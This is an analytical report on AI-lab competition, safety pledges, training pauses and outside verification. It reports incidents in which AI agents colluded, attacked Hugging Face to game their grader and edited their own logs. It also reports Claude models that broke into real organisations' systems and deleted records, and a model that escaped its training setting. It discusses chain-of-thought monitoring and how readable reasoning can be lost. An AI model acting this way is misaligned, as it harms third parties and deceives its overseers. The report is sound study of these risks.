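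The board had the legal power it needed, but most of a software company's value is in people who can resign. Pressure from investors and from staff with another job waiting best explains why the board gave way. Competition made the staff's threat to leave credible because Microsoft could put the whole team to work at once. The episode is weaker evidence about safety, because OpenAI reported in March 2024 that a law firm's review had found that the directors acted because of a breakdown of trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Nobody knows whether staff would have sided with Altman if the board had been trying to stop a dangerous model.

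A more direct test was OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received that share. If so, the most likely reason is competition, since the same chips could train and run commercial models.

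In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to free its business from the nonprofit's control because it was competing for capital and wanted to raise money on more ordinary terms. It gave up that part of the plan under outside pressure in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The pressure worked partly because the two officials could have gone to court.

Meanwhile, people responsible for safety were leaving or changing jobs. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, lost its second head in less than a year in spring 2025. On the day the story appeared, OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which contained the clause described earlier that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones.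 Competition best explains the clause, because only a rival's conduct can trigger it. But having the clause doesn't mean OpenAI has lowered its safeguards, and in August 2026 it enforced the framework against its own next model.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause AI development. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original Responsible Scaling Policy, whose system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Williams and Freund's account show how the policy changed.

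| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Implies a pause if safeguards are not ready; allows looser rules only in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaces some fixed testing rules with general ones; allows six months between full assessments instead of three; lets Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; drops a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
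| 2.2, May 2025 | No longer requires current security measures to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment; turns the strongest future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry; adds regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Make clear that Anthropic may still choose to pause; let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers; allow Anthropic to show fully unredacted reports to fewer staff |

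Anthropic gave technical reasons for most of the early changes. It excluded insiders in May 2025, for example, because it thought that a trick allowing many users to get around the safeguards was a bigger danger than a few employees stealing the weights. It activated those safeguards, known as ASL-3, the same month, so a sceptic might conclude that it had adjusted the standard to what it could meet, which could be true even if the technical reason is too.

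The 2026 rewrite is different because Anthropic (2026) openly attributed it to circumstances outside the company, and gave three reasons:

- **Tests had become ambiguous.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
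- **Governments had moved slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together.
- **One company could not meet the highest standards alone.** Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

The policy also argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave Business Insider similar reasons, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

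Williams and Freund point out that the clause about rivals added in 2024 had already made the old commitment conditional, but the rewrite changed the default. If a future model needed protection against theft by a foreign government, the old policy required Anthropic to provide that protection or pause, unless a rival had gone ahead without it. Anthropic now recommends the protection to everyone but need not provide it until others do or until it has a clear lead.

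People disagree about whether this broke a promise. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, noted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post he wrote in a personal capacity, that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

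The change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not contain. Competition is the best explanation, and Anthropic comes close to saying so. But Anthropic also admits in the policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew the commitment before keeping it would have meant falling behind. This is better than secretly breaking the commitment, but it means that a safety framework can fail even if no company violates it.

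Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite, but came to prefer an honest statement to a promise that Anthropic probably would not have kept. They argue that the old rule gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a very expensive pause. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They also thought Anthropic's own reasoning meant it should be pressing harder for regulation. Anthropic published its legislative proposal about three months later.

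Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress, in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when every competitor close to having one can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker. The leading companies are so closely matched that the first situation looks unlikely, and the second requires strong evidence about rivals that Anthropic may never get. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

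Anthropic did not weaken any of its existing safeguards. In 2025 it applied the ASL-3 protections, including filters that block dangerous questions about weapons, although it was not sure that its model required them. This showed restraint, at what Anthropic calls a reasonable cost to the company. So far, Anthropic has kept the commitments it could afford, but it withdrew the one that might have stopped its business.

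### OpenAI's training pauses

In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Anthropic had by then stopped promising to pause in this way. OpenAI then resumed some of the work but kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the triggers were the July attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the Preparedness Framework.

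The framework required stronger safeguards before work on Astra could continue (ARY News, *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*, 2026). OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use. The company also reported significant costs and delays to its research.

The pause came at a bad time for OpenAI's finances. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue grew to $6.7 billion in the second quarter while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was more than $11.5 billion, and some OpenAI investors were disappointed.

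Sceptics quoted in the same article replied that outsiders cannot tell a safety pause from a training run that is going badly. Altman also said that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the slowdown would affect later ones. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, about five weeks after it stopped the Astra work that did not meet its new security rules. Demand was so high that OpenAI had to halt new sign-ups for its $200 subscription, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

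The best explanation for OpenAI's August pause is that an accident and a test result had shown the company a specific danger. The July petition by AI company employees added outside pressure to pause. But months before the accident, two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a letter from 20 House Democrats described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). The letter, which relies on New York Times reporting, says the executives answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. By this account, OpenAI put its competitive schedule ahead of the warning and paused only after the attack.

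The second pause is stronger evidence of restraint. On 20 September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a faulty setting during training and contacted an outside chatbot. A model that OpenAI had assigned to watch the training detected this, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. There were no reports of damage like that at Hugging Face, but OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

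OpenAI had already used a lot of computing power on AI agents that searched its training systems for weaknesses. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found some in almost every service that still had an outside connection. OpenAI then decided to train frontier models without internet access, using stored copies of web pages instead.

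Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had suggested that disconnecting the data centres would in effect mean moving research teams into them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). He questioned whether the benefits would justify the burden if no other company did the same. Anthropic had in fact begun restricting its newest models' access two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy. This is a small example of the race to the top, although both companies had recently had accidents and may have reached the same conclusion independently.

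OpenAI also tightened its rules. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, argues that a company should have to document its safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release. Unlike Anthropic's rewrite, this change made stopping more likely, but OpenAI still writes and applies the rules and can revise them.

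OpenAI's own monitoring started the September pause, so evidence again explains it better than outside pressure does. OpenAI has since said that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). The two pauses disprove the strongest form of the racing argument, that competition prevents any company from stopping alone. But they lasted less than four weeks in total, and Amodei's case for pacing rests on gaining a year or two.

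### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had been trying to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer. This gives people a chance to notice a plan to cheat or deceive. They feared that companies would adopt new designs that did more of the reasoning in a form nobody could read.

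*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. It found that some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in after the Hugging Face attack, had hired Greenblatt to help examine the records.

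OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders described a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had made public, but did not say what the further breach was. They also denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said using Signal had not been approved but was not the only reason.

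The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although he was the company's main technical contact for METR and "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’*, 2026). Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt about his proposal for preserving monitoring and removed company secrets before sharing it. OpenAI told Wang she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove this access almost a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

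It is unclear from the public evidence who is right. If one of the three safety researchers did pass on Astra's design, most companies would have done what OpenAI did. If none of them did, OpenAI removed three of its most persistent internal critics. In either case, the investigation began with a secret that rivals could have used. Competition is therefore the best explanation for why OpenAI investigated its safety researchers' contacts, but it doesn't show whether the company had good grounds to dismiss the three.

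OpenAI had a similar dispute earlier, in April 2024, when it dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

The dismissals may damage self-governance even if they were fair. Korbak reports that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three asked it to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, keep its models' reasoning readable and tell staff clearly how they may work with outsiders. OpenAI's leaders said they agreed. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it. He adds that good written rules on working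 with outsiders would be a better sign. Later in October OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot with embedded researchers from METR and another nonprofit, so it had not abandoned outside assessment.

### Models held back or released to a few

A company can also show restraint by not selling a model it has already paid to train. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Test results best explain the decision, because they had shown that the model was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic gave up sales to the general public, but it could still charge the organisations it chose. A limited release also suits a company that is short of chips, as OpenAI was in September.

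OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI says the decision was again based on evidence. The cost is hard to estimate from outside the company, but OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, so holding back one version did not stop it from competing.

Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom. Its current policy permits such a delay but would rarely require one. Without a fuller explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic waited out of caution or for ordinary engineering reasons.

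## Does being first in AI bring lasting dominance?

How much a company loses by pausing depends on what rivals can gain in the meantime. A company that would lose only a few weeks of sales can take the time to be careful. But if the first company to reach some level of AI keeps the market permanently, even a six-week delay could ruin the others. In Gan's model of three racing companies, the contest to be first accounted for roughly half of the danger or more.

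Being first in AI could bring lasting dominance in three ways. One company may capture the market, a technical lead may last for years, or a lead may grow by itself once AI speeds up AI research. Each could happen without the others. For example, a company could keep the best model for years and still lose customers to a rival whose slightly weaker model costs a third as much.

### Capturing the market

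*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains why AI might end up with one dominant seller. A developer has to spend heavily on training before it earns anything, but each extra customer then costs little to serve. If training costs $10 billion, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while one with 10 million has to recover $1,000. A general-purpose model also spreads its cost over many uses, from correcting essays to finding errors in software. Spending on computing for frontier models had been roughly tripling every year, so a market that stayed the same size would support fewer developers over time. But the market was growing too, and Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether it would grow faster than the spending.

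User data could add to the leader's advantage. A company with more users learns more about what people want, improves its model and attracts still more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates a market in which this loop, if strong enough, turns competition among a few firms into a monopoly. Korinek and Vipra think user data is not the main source of better models, and note that a laggard can catch up if each new batch of data adds much less than the last. But user data may be becoming more important. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that developers of closed models could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from live users.

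Switching costs are harder to judge. A ChatGPT user gains little when other people join, so the service doesn't attract and keep users the way a social network does. Habit may still keep people from switching, and a business that has built software around one model has to retest that software before moving to another.

OpenAI's experience suggests that an early lead is valuable but not secure. At the end of 2023, its models, including those sold through Microsoft, took 69% of spending on generative AI. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% in 2025, behind Anthropic's 32%, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025).

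OpenAI has held on to consumers better. In late 2025 ChatGPT had about 800 million users and Claude about 20 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* (2025). OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and a month later Alphabet said Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Yet Anthropic, with far fewer users, earned more than OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026.

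Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that the number of business customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September. Net revenue retention was about 900%, so customers who had paid $1 million a year earlier now paid about $9 million on average, after counting those who left. This increase could be a sign of lock-in, but customers would also spend more if the product had become more useful. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. He considers that slow by Anthropic's standards and blames models that users disliked and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, customers can still move their spending within months.

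Prices also don't look like those of a monopoly. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that performance similar to GPT-4's cost about $20 per million tokens (the small units of text that models process) three years ago and costs about $0.40 today. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 scored within one and three points of Claude Fable 5, respectively, at roughly a third of its cost per task. In late October, OpenAI released a mid-tier model at half its predecessor's price.

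Cheaper models have gained usage faster than revenue. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch models, the share of business tokens going to Chinese models rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). Yet closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models there between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, but among large companies generally, 73% use closed models and 57% use open ones, according to Business Standard, so at least 30% use both.

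A few large sellers therefore look more likely than one, at least for now. This makes binding regulation easier to defend, because an authority would have few companies to watch and a review that delayed all of them would not destroy their businesses. It also gives governments less reason to build a single public project to counter a monopoly. The chip market is more concentrated. Nvidia had 98% of sales of graphics chips for data centres in early 2024, according to one estimate cited by Korinek and Vipra, and a public laboratory would probably have to buy from it too.

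### How long a technical lead lasts

Three companies have alternated at the top of Artificial Analysis' combined index in 2026. The table draws on the firm's own announcements in *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), in June and in September, and on two reports by The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* and *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The last two changes of leader come from PYMNTS, in *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* and *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

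| 2026 | First place | Lead over the next company |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | Not reported |
| Later in February | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 4 points |
| End of April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 points |
| June | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | Nearly 5 points |
| September | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Tied |
| 28 October | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | Not reported |
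| November | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | About 5 points |

Google's model fell from first place to third in the 20 days to 17 November. The tests changed during the year, so scores in different rows are not comparable, but the rankings show how quickly rivals can respond.

Open-weight developers trail proprietary ones by a few months. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) summarises Raschka's measurements of the lag at each open model's release: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag has grown since its release only because no better open model has appeared.

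Other methods give longer lags. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimates a lag of 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or accidentally train it on the answers, so the private results are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

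Not everyone who can download a model has the hardware to run it. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla's recommended set-up needs at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fitted on one server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fitted on one chip scored 23 points below.

The short lag also depends on a few companies continuing to publish their model weights. In Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, the second-best open model, Tencent's Hy4, scores 11 points below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. @IT reports that Meta has moved from open to closed models, that Moonshot has tightened its licence terms and that developers are taking longer to release weights, increasingly for commercial reasons. If Moonshot stopped publishing its weights, the lag could grow quickly.

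A lead of a few months gives regulators enough time to get vulnerable software repaired, but it is much less than the year or two that Amodei wants for safety research. A single public project that left out China would also be limited to a lead of a few months.

### How a lead could grow by itself

The first company to automate its research could turn a small head start into a large one. Its model would help it build a better model, which would help even more with the next. Korinek and Vipra call this an "intelligence feedback loop" and warn that it could keep widening the company's lead, as long as progress does not become harder too fast. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought describes an extreme version. He says that perhaps only dozens of top researchers drive the biggest advances today, whereas a company with AI of similar ability could run thousands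 or millions of copies.

AI already does some of the work of developing AI. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In one open-ended safety project, two researchers closed 23% of a performance gap in about a week, while a group of AI agents closed 97% for about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

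The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI and estimates that the true rate is between 1.3 and 3 times the old one. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

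The result still changed some informed opinions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

OpenAI's figures are more modest, and people remain central to its research. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code for the systems that run finished models.

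### What could stop it

Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, far more than the 1.9-fold rise in the pace of progress. Some of the difference arises because the newest models had existed for only part of the year. People may also overestimate their gains. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked, because people can use AI for work they would never have done by hand, such as building an elaborate chart.

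Bottlenecks could explain much of the rest. Suppose a hypothetical 12-month project spends half its time on writing code and half on waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster, the project still takes six and a half months, so the research goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Making the coding 100 times faster would raise this to just under two.

Anthropic names several possible bottlenecks:

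- **Computing power and energy:** experiments need chips and electricity, and factories and power grids take years to expand.
- **Human review:** engineers may be unable to check code as quickly as AI writes it.
- **Research judgement:** people are still better at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust.

OpenAI's researchers seem to find chips especially scarce. To keep their coding agents for three months, they said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's staff. When a separate question asked about computing power instead, the median was 30%.

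METR saw no significant bottlenecks to further progress, though Anthropic redacted that analysis too. A shortage of chips might also help the leader stay ahead, because the company with the most revenue can buy the most chips. Anthropic has committed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz.

### When a three-month lead widens

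Faster research does not by itself widen a developer's lead, because rivals can speed up too. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* observes that all of America's major frontier developers have begun automating their research.

| Units of progress per month | Gap after a year | Time the follower needs to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 3 units | 3 months |
| Both 2 | 3 units | 1.5 months |
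| Leader 2, follower 1.5 | 9 units | 6 months |
| Leader 2, follower 1 | 15 units | 15 months |
| Leader 1.5, follower 2 | Follower leads by 3 units | It caught up after 6 months |
| Both double their speed every six months, with the follower three months behind on the same path | 12 units | 3 months |

In the last row, which shows the feedback loop, the leader's advantage in ability quadruples, but the follower still reaches every level three months later, because its own models then help it as much as the leader's models helped the leader. The delay grows only if the leader has something the follower will still lack three months later, such as more chips or a secret method. Even a constant delay could be dangerous if the gap in ability let the leader do something irreversible, such as disabling its rivals' computers.

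The public record looks more like the rows in which both speed up. If Anthropic had worked at 1.9 times the old pace for a year while its rivals stayed at 1, it would have gained almost 11 months on them. Instead, Google took first place in October 2026, and Moonshot was only about two months behind Anthropic's public models when it released its model's weights in November. Followers may have automated their own research, copied the leaders or both. However, when METR reported, Anthropic had three internal models better than any public model, so its real lead could be larger.

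This uncertainty strengthens the case for regulating internal use. A company could build several generations of models before releasing one, and an authority that checked only releases would learn about a growing lead too late. Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring leading developers to share research results and give outsiders quick access to their best tools. That would slow the loop's effect on competition, but it conflicts with withholding dangerous models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

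If a lead in AI reinforces itself, rivals might be unable to check whoever holds it. That would also strengthen both the argument for a single public project, since a company could otherwise hold the lead, and the argument against one, since the project's directors would hold it.

### Racing for a prize that may not exist

Companies act on what they expect, and some of their leaders expect a great deal from a loop in which AI models train their successors. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Axios in May 2026 that there was a better than 60% chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to go public as a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve such a loop. RAND's *How AI Can Automate AI Research and Development* (2024) had already argued that companies able to speed up their research had the best chance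 of capturing the market.

OpenAI's leaders have acted as if their position were fragile. After Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and paused work on advertising, shopping and health products to improve ChatGPT, according to Asianet Newsable. This shows that they feared falling behind, but a company would react the same way whether it stood to lose a few months of sales or its entire business.

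It is also hard to tell whether investors expect one company to dominate. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in late October, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. A $1.5 trillion valuation could reflect a secure share of a divided market or a 25% chance of a $6 trillion monopoly. Microsoft and Nvidia have backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they either expect more than one winner or do not know which company will win.

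A mistaken belief that being first brings a monopoly can start a race even if nobody is confident in it. Suppose that skipping two months of tests raises a company's chance of being first by ten percentage points, but adds a 2% chance of an accident that would cost it $500 billion, an expected cost of $10 billion. If being first is worth an extra $50 billion, skipping the tests gains only $5 billion on average, so the company should do them. If being first brings a monopoly worth an extra $1 trillion, skipping them gains $100 billion on average. The company will therefore skip the tests if it thinks there is more than about a 5% chance that being first brings a monopoly.

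Nothing measured in 2026 can bring the chance of lasting dominance below 5%, so better evidence about the market is unlikely to calm the race by itself. Making the tests compulsory for every company would help whether or not being first brings lasting dominance. Any country that stayed outside a single public project would still have the same fear.

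## Can outsiders verify what an AI company does?

Compulsory tests help only if someone outside the company can find out whether it ran them properly and what they showed. The same is true of safety frameworks, pacing agreements and licences. The investigations that followed the break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026 are the best evidence so far of how much outsiders can learn.

### The attack on Hugging Face

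OpenAI had given the roughly 1,200 agents in the July incident separate hacking tasks and meant to keep them apart. The agents found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on 21 July. It knew about the attack by 20 July at the latest, because it had collected the agents' messages that day. Its researchers later said the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, but it is unclear whether anyone noticed at the time.

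OpenAI ran its own investigation and had the security firm CrowdStrike check the main findings. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI also invited METR to investigate. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

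They found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. Flaws in the benchmark had made many agents' tasks impossible to complete as instructed, and these agents were looking for a way to fool the program that would grade them. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined in. Some agents also altered parts of their own records. METR found such changes in about 7% of the records it examined. All the changes it found were small experiments, but it could not rule out having missed others.

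OpenAI was fairly generous with its data. At first it planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records, which it selected by searching for signs of the break-in. When METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and eventually provided about 1,300 unredacted records. METR estimates that these covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

OpenAI also set the dates METR could examine and could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the work. The two sides agreed to exclude whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training and whether the company had investigated properly. Break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July were also out of scope. METR could therefore describe in detail what the agents did but could hardly judge how the company had acted. A regulator deciding whether to fine OpenAI would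 need to know whether the company should have acted sooner, which METR's investigation cannot settle.

The records were also far too long for three people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to find and summarise the important passages. GPT-5.6 Sol is one of OpenAI's own models, and about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of it. It made mistakes that the team took some time to notice and often accepted the attackers' point of view uncritically, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied.

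### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. It found a fourth in August, while gathering records to share with METR. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside testing firm. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a faulty setting had left the connection open.

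In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. An unreleased research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after it was unable to abandon its task.

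Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had often written that they were in a simulation. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company also told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later walked back that claim. Dario Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

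By September Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the original record and gave it stronger evidence that its targets were real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. It was much more likely to identify a system as real when the researchers showed it the same evidence without the earlier part of the task. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that allowed them to continue. It admitted that it should not have relied on Claude's own account of its beliefs.

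This correction was candid, and Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found no other case as serious. But for about a month the public had only the company's first explanation, which was more favorable to it. The fourth incident might also have stayed hidden if Anthropic had not been preparing records for an outsider. METR has since agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. The terms are broader than OpenAI's were, because METR can see records from outside the dates of the incidents and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

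The incidents also show that outside testing can be dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new requirements, such as isolating the test and monitoring it continuously, for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic suspended these organisations' hacking tests while it drew up the rules. This was sensible, but a company that can suspend outside tests for safety reasons could also suspend them because it disliked the results.

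### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk claims

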